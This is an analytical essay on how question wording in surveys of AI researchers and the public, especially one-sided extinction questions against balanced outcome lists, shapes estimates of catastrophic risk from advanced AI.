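# One-sided and paired questions in surveys about the outcomes of advanced AI

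## What these surveys ask and what makes a question one-sided

Surveys about the outcomes of advanced AI ask people how likely very capable machines are to turn out well or badly for humanity. Researchers have put such questions to AI specialists since the early 1970s and, more recently, to the general public. Most current surveys ask for a percentage. Nobody can check that percentage against past cases, so the wording of the question matters a good deal.

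Survey writers have to decide whether to ask about disaster alone. A one-sided question asks for the probability of a bad outcome (or of a good one) without naming an outcome of the opposite kind. Paired questions ask about both kinds, either separately or in one list. In principle, the choice of format doesn't change how likely a disaster is, but evidence is needed to tell whether it changes people's answers.

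Some of the most prominent figures in the field come from surveys that used both kinds. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of the two questions:

| | Outcome list | Extinction-only question |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | High-level machine intelligence will exist at some point | None |
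| Outcomes in the question | From "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" down through "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" |
| Period | "in the long run" | No limit, except in one version: "within the next 100 years" |
| Answer | Five probabilities that add to 100% | One probability |
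| First AI Impacts survey to use it | 2016 | 2022 |

In these surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first question is a sum-to-100 list, in which the respondent divides 100% of the probability among the outcomes. We call the outcome in the second question an extinction-level outcome.

The list of five outcomes is the older of the two. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that 170 of about 550 invited experts answered. Its five options had the same names, and the web form showed the running total in green if it was 100% and in red otherwise. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which used a similar five-point scale and a stricter definition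 of HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked machine-learning researchers about the same five outcomes. Müller and Bostrom had explained only the bad end of the scale, with "existential catastrophe" in brackets, but from 2016 the good end had an example too, which made the list a little more even.

AI Impacts added the extinction-only question because the levels of badness in the old list "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", according to Katja Grace, who leads the surveys (Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*). She wanted to know whether people who put 10% on "extremely bad" had extinction in mind or something milder (also explained in AI Impacts, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*). The 2022 survey included two versions of the question, one about AI advances in general and one about human inability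 to control AI. AI Impacts added the version with the 100-year limit in 2023. None of the three mentions a good outcome, so comparing them cannot show how mentioning one would affect the answers.

Recent surveys still use one-sided wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered a lightly edited copy of the extinction-only question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how likely each of 24 AI risks was to lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths.

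### Five kinds of asymmetry

A question can lean towards the bad side in several ways, and it can have one of these features without the others.

A question is most plainly one-sided when it includes no good outcome. The extinction-only question and the exercise with 24 risks are both examples. Experts in that exercise also considered a second, better future, in which governments and companies adopt pragmatic mitigations, but they were still estimating the chance of catastrophe.

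A question may also name a good outcome that is much milder than the bad one. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, which Donald Michie published in 1973. Michie asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. He also asked about "significant industrial spin-off", which is good but far smaller in scale than a takeover. The AI Impacts list is much better matched, although "rapid growth in human flourishing" need not be permanent, as extinction is. A good outcome would have to be both enormous and permanent to match extinction.

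Questions also differ in how many categories they give to good and bad outcomes. The AI Impacts list has two good outcomes, a neutral one and two bad ones. A different list could cover the same range with "good", "neutral", "bad", "very bad" and "extinction", which would make three of the five categories bad. The way a question divides all possible outcomes into categories is its partition. A one-sided question's partition has only two parts, the disaster and everything else. Replacing the AI Impacts list with the extinction-only question therefore removes the good outcomes and also cuts the number of categories from five to two. Psychologists have reasons to expect the cut in categories to affect answers by itself.

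The order of options and questions can also influence answers. The AI Impacts list runs from best to worst, so "extremely bad" comes last. A change in answers caused by what people read earlier in a questionnaire is called a question-order effect. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which Grace published in October 2025, about half of the respondents in 2023 saw questions on everyday AI risks, such as misinformation and authoritarian control, before the first mention of extinction. A balanced list can therefore come directly after a block of questions about harm.

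The last asymmetry is in the form of the answer. In a sum-to-100 list, a respondent who raises "extremely bad" from 5% to 10% has to take five points from other outcomes. With separate boxes for the chance of a very good outcome and the chance of a very bad one, a respondent can write 60% in both. Both formats count as paired. A test that compares a one-sided question with a sum-to-100 list changes the answer format as well as whether good outcomes are mentioned, so if the answers differ, researchers cannot tell which change was responsible.

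### When two different answers are a mistake

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording or format that should not affect them. Recognising one requires knowing which answers are logically consistent, which depends mostly on two rules of probability.

The first rule is that a part cannot be more likely than the whole. Extinction because humans lose control of AI is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Likewise, extinction within 100 years cannot be more likely than extinction at any time. AI Impacts relies on this rule when it pools its three versions. If researchers put at least 5% on the outcome within a century, they should put at least 5% on its ever happening.

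The second rule is that outcomes which exclude each other and together cover every case sum to 100%. If E stands for an extinction-level outcome, then

P(E) + P(not E) = 100%.

A survey question about an outcome E can leave "not E" as a single unnamed remainder or divide it into four named outcomes, some of them very good. A coherent respondent should give the same P(E) either way, because "not E" includes those outcomes whether or not the question names them.

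All of this assumes that both questions are about the same event. The two AI Impacts questions are not quite. Take an invented respondent who thinks there is an 80% chance that anyone ever builds HLMI. If it exists, she gives 6% to an extinction-level outcome and another 4% to futures that are extremely bad in some other way, say lasting mass misery with humans still in charge. If it never exists, she sees a 1% chance that weaker AI brings about an extinction-level outcome anyway. On the list, which tells her to assume HLMI, she should write 6% + 4% = 10% for "extremely bad". On the extinction-only question, which has no such assumption, she should write

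0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5%.

One answer is twice the other and she has made no error.

The gap can also run the other way. Someone may expect humans to hand over power permanently to machines that treat them kindly, and may count that as permanent disempowerment but not as extremely bad. That person could rightly give a higher answer to the extinction-only question. So a difference between the two AI Impacts questions, in either direction, does not establish a framing effect unless something rules out these differences in meaning as the cause.

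Questions about dates provide a cleaner case. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and others for its probability by fixed years. Both ask for points on the same curve, and Grace and colleagues describe them as logically equivalent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years for a 50% chance, and the second group's a wait of 34. This is a large framing effect among people with quantitative training. In the same paper, Grace and colleagues are more cautious about a gap of roughly 70 years between forecasts for machines that can do all tasks and machines that can do all occupations, since respondents may not have taken these to be the same event.

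### Averages, and who answered what

Surveys summarize many answers in a few numbers, and the choice of average matters a great deal. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted. If five people say 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, mostly because of the one person who said 64%. In Müller and Bostrom's question about dates, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few late dates raised the mean.

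When respondents divide 100% among a list of outcomes, the mean answers also total 100%, but the medians may not. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists median answers of 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% for the five outcomes, which total 60%. The five means total 99% because of rounding. Müller and Bostrom's 18% for "extremely bad" is a mean, while the 5% from the 2016 AI Impacts survey is a median, so the two figures alone are weak evidence of a change in opinion.

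The median has its own weakness, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023 the median was 5% for extinction from AI in general and 10% for extinction through loss of control, even though the first includes the second. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 47% for the general question and 51% for the narrower one, and that difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. With 1,321 people in one group and 661 in the other, chance alone could fairly easily produce a four-point gap.

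Different people answered the two versions, so the reversal cannot show that any one person broke a rule. When the same pattern appeared in 2022, in much smaller groups, AI Impacts pointed out that separate random groups are not logically required to agree. It also allowed that respondents might have made a real error of judgment and found the more specific story more believable. This design, which survey researchers call a split-ballot experiment, still has a strong advantage. Each person sees only one version, so an earlier answer to the other version cannot influence the reply, and with large enough groups a difference must come from the wording.

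A survey can instead ask the same people both questions. Comparing each person's two answers removes the effect of differences between people and shows when someone contradicts themselves. However, the first answer may influence the second, since people remember what they wrote and like to look consistent. Randomising which question comes first can reduce this problem.

AI Impacts used both designs in 2023, for different purposes. Every respondent received the outcome list and, near the end, one of three extinction-only questions, chosen at random. Comparing the list with an extinction-only question therefore means comparing answers from the same people, always in the same order, while comparing the extinction-only versions means comparing different groups. The extinction-only questions were one-sided in their wording, but every respondent had already estimated the probability of the good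 outcomes on the list, including human flourishing.

Comparisons between separate surveys are weaker than either design. Both the Harvard audience and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 answered one-sided questions, but the audience's median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, while the researchers' median was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives several likely causes for the difference: an audience that had chosen to attend, a different population, an added remark about "unimpeded" progress, a choice of ranges instead of a free numerical answer, and more than two years of advances in AI.

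## AI researchers who answered both kinds of question

The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides the closest available comparison between one-sided and balanced questions, because the same researchers answered both. The list of five outcomes came early in the questionnaire, and the software did not let the 2,778 respondents skip it. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, 97% answered the list and 95% answered one of the three extinction-only questions, so the two sets of figures describe almost the same people. The table gives the 2023 results from Grace and colleagues alongside those from 2022.

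| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" on the list | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad" on the list | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
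| The same, from human inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The format seems to matter when one compares the means, but not the medians. When the results came out in January 2024, the headlines were about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. That 5% is the median both on the list and on the plain extinction-only question, which is about AI advances in general and has no time limit. The mean is 9% on the list and 16.2% on the extinction-only question.

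Equal medians are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Suppose five people write 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% for "extremely bad" on the list, and later write 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50% for extinction. The median is 5% both times, but the mean rises from 7.6% to 15.6%. Answers above 5% can change a lot without moving the median, because so many people choose 5% when they want a small but serious number.

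Something like this seems to have happened. On the list, one in ten respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 25% or more. For the extinction-only question, Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range of 19 points, which is the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up when all answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The lower answer cannot be below zero, so the upper one is at least 19%, and at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more. On the question about inability to control AI, the range was 29 points, so at least a quarter gave 29% or more.

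In some subgroups, even the medians differed. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9% on the extinction-only questions, and those with first degrees from Asia gave 10%. Both groups gave a median of 5% for "extremely bad" on the list. The subgroup figures appear to pool the three extinction-only questions, one of which had a median of 10% in the whole sample. Pooling is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because the pooled median for all respondents was 5%.

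### Which figure should be higher

Consistent respondents who read the questions in the obvious way should have given a higher figure on the list, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and the list is conditional on HLMI existing. But the mean for the plain extinction-only question is seven points higher than the list's, and even the version limited to 100 years has a mean five points higher.

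Weaker AI could in theory make up the difference, since the extinction-only question also covers worlds where HLMI never exists. The sum is easy to check. Writing E for an extinction-level outcome,

P(E) = P(HLMI) × P(E if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(E if no HLMI).

Suppose respondents see an 80% chance that HLMI ever exists, and suppose that everything they put under "extremely bad" was an extinction-level outcome, so that P(E if HLMI) is 9%. To reach 16.2% overall, the last term has to satisfy

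16.2% = 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × P(E if no HLMI),

which gives 45%. AI that never managed to outdo human workers at every task would need a 45% chance of destroying or permanently disempowering humanity, five times the risk from AI that did. The sum treats the average respondent as a single person, but allowing people to differ doesn't rescue it. However the beliefs are spread across respondents, the figure cannot fall below 36% if the average chance of no HLMI is 20%. Few researchers can have believed that.

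A difference in meaning is more plausible. The list does not mention disempowerment, so some respondents may have thought of it only when they read the later question. Others may have thought of it both times and counted it as "on balance bad", which had a mean of 18%, large enough to include the seven points. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace lists this ambiguity among the survey's real weaknesses. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and she suspects that literal extinction was a small share of what people had in mind.

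Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the different questions as "mostly consistent". They suggest that, because the figures are close, most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined were extinction or something equivalent. This explanation fits the medians but fits the means badly, because the mean probability given to extinction-level outcomes was higher than the mean given to all "extremely bad" outcomes. Either many people did not class extinction-level outcomes as "extremely bad", or the change of question raised their estimates.

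### What else differed between the two questions

The missing good outcomes are only one possible cause of the rise. Answers to the list had to add up to 100%, and respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined 52% on average. Anyone who filled in the list from the top gave "extremely bad" whatever was left. Having fewer categories may also have raised the later answers, because people who are unsure tend towards an equal split, which is 20% each with five categories and 50% each with two.

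The fixed order could have hidden some of the effect, since people had already considered the good outcomes and may have wanted their second answer to match their first. If so, a survey that asked only about extinction would have produced an even higher mean. But the questions in between could have exaggerated the effect. AI Impacts showed about half of the respondents a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a highly capable system will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Those respondents probably read it after the list and before the extinction-only question, so it may have raised their second answer.

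The 2022 survey weakens the simplest explanation, that the missing good outcomes caused the whole gap. If they had, the gap should have been similar in both years, since the wording of these questions hardly changed. In 2022 the mean answer was 14% on the list and 15.7% on the plain extinction-only question, a gap of less than two points. In 2023 the gap was more than seven points. However, only 149 people answered the plain question in 2022, so chance could easily have moved their mean by three or four points. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions between the two surveys, and recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two. The wider recruitment probably matters little, since in 2023 the researchers from the two original venues had opinions very similar to everyone else's.

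The gap grew almost entirely because the mean for the list fell by five points, while the mean for the plain extinction question stayed about the same. Someone who followed only the list would conclude that AI researchers became noticeably less worried between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. So the choice of format can affect the apparent trend in answers as well as their level.

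### Comparing each person's two answers

The averages can be used to calculate the minimum share of people whose answers rose from below 10% to 10% or more, though they do not show how each person answered. The plain extinction-only question went to a random group, so about 38% of that group should have given 10% or more to "extremely bad" on the list, like the sample as a whole. When the same people answered the extinction question, 47% gave 10% or more. At least 9% of them must therefore have put "extremely bad" below 10% and then put an extinction-level outcome at 10% or above. For the question about inability to control AI, the minimum is 13%. The real shares are probably larger, because this method counts only people who crossed the 10% line and assumes that nobody crossed it in the other direction.

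Grace and colleagues do not report a person-by-person comparison of answers to the two risk questions. Neither does the main reanalysis of the data, Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), because its "sole focus" is timing. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can make the comparison and find the real shares. The code for the reanalysis is also public, as AI Impacts announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (December 2024).

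The comparison would be useful because very different patterns can produce the same averages. If most people raised their answer by a few points, the likely cause would be some general feature of the format. If most people repeated their first answer and a small group jumped from 5% to 60%, a difference in interpretation would be more likely, perhaps because some people expect disempowerment but don't regard it as extremely bad. The equal medians are some evidence of the second pattern, but not proof. The data would also show whether the size of the jump depended on which of the three extinction-only questions people received.

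The data could also show whether a run of questions about harm changes the answers to a balanced list that comes after it. The half of the sample that was asked about everyday risks before any mention of extinction (1,345 people) rated how much concern eleven possible harms deserved, including engineered viruses and a powerful AI system whose wrongly set goals cause a catastrophe. This half was chosen at random, so comparing it with the other half would serve as a split-ballot experiment, but neither the FAQ nor the journal article makes that comparison. With well over a thousand people in each half, a difference of two or three points in the mean for "extremely bad" should be detectable. The same method would work for Russell's argument, which was also shown to about half of the sample.

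### The narrower question with the higher answer

The three extinction-only questions provide a cleaner test of wording because they were assigned to respondents at random. The question about human inability to control AI is narrower than the plain one, so it should logically get a lower figure, but it got a higher one in both years.

Chance could explain the different medians in 2023, but it is a less likely explanation for the different means, which were 19.4% for the narrower question and 16.2% for the broader one. Given the standard deviations and group sizes that Grace and colleagues report, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. In 2022 the mean was also higher for the narrower question, by 4.8 points, though with about 150 people in each group that result is not convincing on its own.

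In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace cautiously treats the answers only as a lower bound of 5% on the overall danger, and she does not try to explain why the narrower question has the higher median. The larger 2023 sample gives some support to the earlier suggestion that respondents find a more specific story more believable.

Neither of these questions mentions a good outcome, so one-sidedness cannot explain the difference in their answers. Adding a few words about how the disaster happens raised the mean by three points, even though a disaster with a specified cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. A change of wording, rather than the absence of good outcomes, could therefore explain a fair part of the seven-point gap between the list and the plain question.

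### How sensitive the same experts were elsewhere

AI researchers' answers about dates suggest that the way a question is asked can sway even people with quantitative training. The forecasts of 17 and 34 years for a 50% chance of HLMI come from curves that AI Impacts fitted to people's answers, so the fitting may have created some of the difference. The raw answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis rule that out as the main cause. Researchers asked for a number of years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. Those asked for probabilities gave a median of only 30% for HLMI within 20 years, and their median reached 50% at 40 years.

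The other large gap is between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The combined forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks by 2047, but the corresponding year for all occupations is 2116. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question asked only about feasibility. The two risk questions are similarly hard to compare, because they differed in format, preceding questions and meaning.

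Readers seldom see both versions. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the paper, and found seven that gave a date for all tasks or all occupations. Six of them gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks. To address this, Adamczewski pools the two sets of answers into a single forecast, which puts the 50% point at 2073. The risk questions would be harder to pool, since one of them assumes HLMI and the other doesn't. Adamczewski also suggests that when answers depend this heavily on framing, expert opinion may be "undefined or unstable", in which case researchers may have no settled estimate for a better question to uncover.

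One change of wording made practically no difference to the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and for half of them added work on biased models to the examples of such research. But respondents were choosing on a scale from "much less" to "much more", and most already had a clear leaning. They have far less to base an answer on when estimating the probability of an unprecedented event, so the results about dates are probably a better guide to how wording affects answers to the risk questions.

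### Dietterich's objection and Grace's reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He objected in particular to questions that require respondents to assume HLMI will exist, because not every researcher accepts that it will, and he thought almost any answer to them could support an alarming conclusion. He would prefer a careful analysis of each risk and benefit.

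Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. Van Erven complained that it encourages speculation about extinction without describing how extinction would happen.

The results do not fit these complaints neatly, though the complaints are reasonable. The assumption about HLMI appears in the five-outcome list, which is the balanced question and had the lower mean. Questions that dropped the assumption and asked about extinction directly had higher answers. The question about inability to control AI supplies the missing mechanism, if only vaguely, and it had the highest answers of all. A survey that met both objections might well report more alarming numbers. Dietterich's broader point, that a question about extinction promotes the idea of extinction, is a claim about one-sided wording, and the means are at least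 compatible with it.

Grace replied in the magazine that people should know whether most AI researchers regard extinction as a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She gives a more detailed defence in the AI Impacts FAQ, where she responds to critics in general and does not name Dietterich. One worry is that sceptics quit when they saw what the survey was about. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5% in the worst case, where everyone who left or skipped the question belonged to the least concerned group.

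That calculation leaves out people like Dietterich, who looked at the questions and answered none. Grace and colleagues count 492 people who opened the survey and left in this way, about 15% of all who opened it. On the list, 57.8% of 2,704 respondents, or about 1,563 people, gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. If all 492 would have answered below 5%, those 1,563 would make up 49% of the enlarged group, and the median would fall just below 5%. That assumption is extreme, because the survey did not mention extinction until its third page, and Grace thinks many of these people had left by then. Researchers also ignore surveys for more ordinary reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work.

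Grace also replies to the criticism that the survey dwells on existential risk. She points out that half the sample considered everyday harms first and that the extinction-only question came at the end. This is a good reply to the concern that the subject scared sceptics away, but it is less convincing on framing, because a block of eleven harms is hardly a neutral lead-in to a question about extinction. Its effect on the answers will remain unknown until someone compares the two halves of the sample.

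Her strongest evidence comes from people with no stake in the debate. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% on the extinction-only questions, the same as the whole sample, so committed worriers are not responsible for the 5%. But people who have barely considered a subject may be the most easily influenced by a question's wording, so this result cannot show that the wording did not bias the answers. The researchers who had thought most about the subject gave a higher median, 9%. This suggests that further reflection would not have made the worry disappear, though worried people may simply think about the subject more.

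Two tables in the journal article seem to conflict on this point. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave "extremely bad" a probability above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little. In the other, the median for "extremely bad" is 5% in both groups. If the tables use the same groups, they cannot both be right, because a median of 5% means that at most half of the answers are above 5%. The published data should make it possible to correct the error. Until then, the claim that thinking more goes with higher answers is better supported by the extinction-only medians than by the list.

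Grace also considers the worry that "5%" may be a loose way of saying "tiny", but she doubts that it applies here. The worry grew after members of the public gave far lower figures when researchers asked them for odds of one in some number. Grace argues that someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. The theory also has trouble explaining answers above 5%, since a person who writes 50% is presumably not trying to express a tiny chance.

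Most of this exchange is about who answered. That matters less than it seems for the effect of format, because almost the same people answered the list and the extinction-only questions. An excess of worried researchers would raise both figures, and might widen the gap between them if worried people react more strongly to the change of question. But it would not by itself make the same person give extinction a higher probability than "extremely bad".

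### Earlier and later surveys

The 2019 survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues used the same list and found an even lower figure. Grace and colleagues give its medians as 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad". The survey's 524 participants had all published at one of the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022.

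At least some of the difference between the 2% median in 2019 and the 5% or 10% from the extinction-only questions must come from the date, the sample or the rest of the questionnaire rather than from the balanced list. The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 used the same list, and all had a median of 5% for "extremely bad", three points higher than in 2019. In 2023, the median for the plain extinction-only question was also 5%.

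AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In the October 2025 FAQ, Grace said the results were "coming soon", and in early January 2026 the FAQ was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog. If the 2024 survey kept both kinds of question, its results can show whether the gap between the means was closer to the two points of 2022 or the seven points of 2023. More recent surveys of researchers may not help with this. In one, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, but a policy preference is weak evidence of the probability a person would give to either outcome.

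## Randomised wording experiments on AI risk with the general public

The AI Impacts surveys cannot separate the effect of leaving out good outcomes from the effects of order, answer format and meaning. A split-ballot experiment could do this by asking half of a large sample about disaster alone and the other half about good and bad outcomes, while keeping everything else the same. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment about AI, with either researchers or the general public.

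The existing studies of the public varied things such as the units of the answer, the word for extinction or the articles people read beforehand. None varied whether the question mentioned a good outcome, so they are only indirect evidence of what mentioning one would do. They show how firmly people hold the probabilities they give, and so how far a change of question might move them. Some of the studies also didn't assign people at random.

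### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate they are, found the largest effect. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the risk of various catastrophes. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. Most of the graduates lived in the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute.

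When the institute asked the graduates for percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures are between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%).

The institute then sent out a follow-up survey with a different kind of question. It listed the odds of ten events, including a coin landing on a given side (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, lower than before by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively.

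This was not a randomised experiment. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the institute went back to the same people who had given the percentages. He describes no control group that answered the percentage question twice. Being asked again may have led some people to think their first answer was wrong, but it is hard to believe that this alone divided the median by several hundred thousand.

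A more serious problem is that the answer format and the examples changed together. There are four possible combinations, and the two sets of medians cover only two of them:

| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5% (any cause), 2% (AI) | – |
| Ten examples, some very rare | – | 1 in 15 million (any cause), 1 in 30 million (AI) |

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers argued about which change was responsible. One thought the format would matter even with very few examples, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections, where the chances are rarely tiny. To this reader, 0.1% feels low and "1 in a thousand" feels high, so someone who wants to express "possible, but extremely unlikely" will choose a much smaller number when answering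 in odds.

Another reader suspected that the examples had caused the tiny numbers, and proposed testing this with two groups. One would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, with lightning listed at 0.0003%. The other would answer in odds after seeing more common events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die and a 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. The percentage group would give the tiny numbers if the examples were responsible, and the odds group would if the format was.

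A later follow-up gives some support to the second reader. The institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and Karger says that several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may be bad at judging small probabilities, or they may have wanted to say that the risk is as low as risks get. If they meant that, "1 in 30 million" is hardly an estimate. But "2%" may be no better, because it is close to the bottom of the scale for anyone who thinks in whole percentages.

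Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%. People can differ on whether such a number is reassuring or alarming.

The answer format changed people's estimates of AI risk relative to other dangers much less than it changed their absolute estimates. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals think, but these results suggest that surveys of the public may be better at ranking risks than at measuring their size.

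### Whether experts would do the same

The news usually reports experts' estimates, so it matters whether those would drop as sharply. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views that the format would influence less, and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities than the public is.

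The reader who had raised the problem agreed that the effect would be smaller, but asked how much smaller. The public's answers fell by almost six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Suppose the superforecasters' answers fell by three and the experts' by four. The employee would have been right that the effect was smaller, but the tournament's median estimates for AI would have fallen to about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for experts. The eightfold disagreement between the two groups, one of the tournament's main findings, would also have disappeared.

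Some evidence suggests that the participants' views were settled. Over four months of discussion, with cash prizes for persuasive explanations, the experts' median for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. However, people with firm views on the arguments can still be unsure what probability to give. A superforecaster who is sure that the danger is remote might write 0.4% on one form and 1 in 100,000 on another, and feel equally comfortable with both.

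Karger is concerned that the public had given roughly the same percentages as the specialists before changing them so drastically. That is a reason for caution, but one person may have arrived at 2% by adding up several scenarios, while another may just have picked a small number.

The surveys of AI researchers don't show whether experts' estimates of extinction risk also depend on how the probability is asked for, because AI Impacts asked for it in the same way in all three versions of its extinction-only question. The researchers' forecasts of dates did change with the form of the question, but far less than the public's answers did. A direct test would be to give experts the "1 in X" question. As of September 2024, the institute had not done so, though Karger said it might.

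He also described an experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on how best to ask about unlikely events. Researchers can check answers about deaths from lightning or falling fridges to find out which question format produces the most accurate ones. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats do better than others. Even the most accurate format might not work as well for extinction, which has no past frequency to compare with. Karger and colleagues accept that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict unprecedented events.

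The percentage question and the "1 in X" question were both one-sided, so the drop doesn't directly show how mentioning good outcomes affects answers. It does suggest that changing the answer format, for example to a list of answers that must sum to 100, could easily outweigh any such effect.

### Arguments with and without counterarguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls that come closer to testing the effect of balance, because some people read only the case for worrying about AI and others also read replies to it. The polls covered about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one. People first estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again.

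The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same, even though many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and estimates tended to go up. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

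The fall in the first poll is unlikely to be chance. If people who change their answer are equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 happens about 1% of the time. The rise in the main poll is less certain. Its split was roughly 100 people to 75, and one that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

The contrast between the polls is suggestive, but AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments. It ran the polls one after the other, so the participants may also have differed.

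The fall was also probably not a framing effect. A counterargument gives people a reason to think disaster is less likely, so they may reasonably lower their estimates after reading one, but a question that only mentions human flourishing gives them no such reason. The polls are therefore better evidence that people respond to one-sided arguments than that they respond to one-sided questions.

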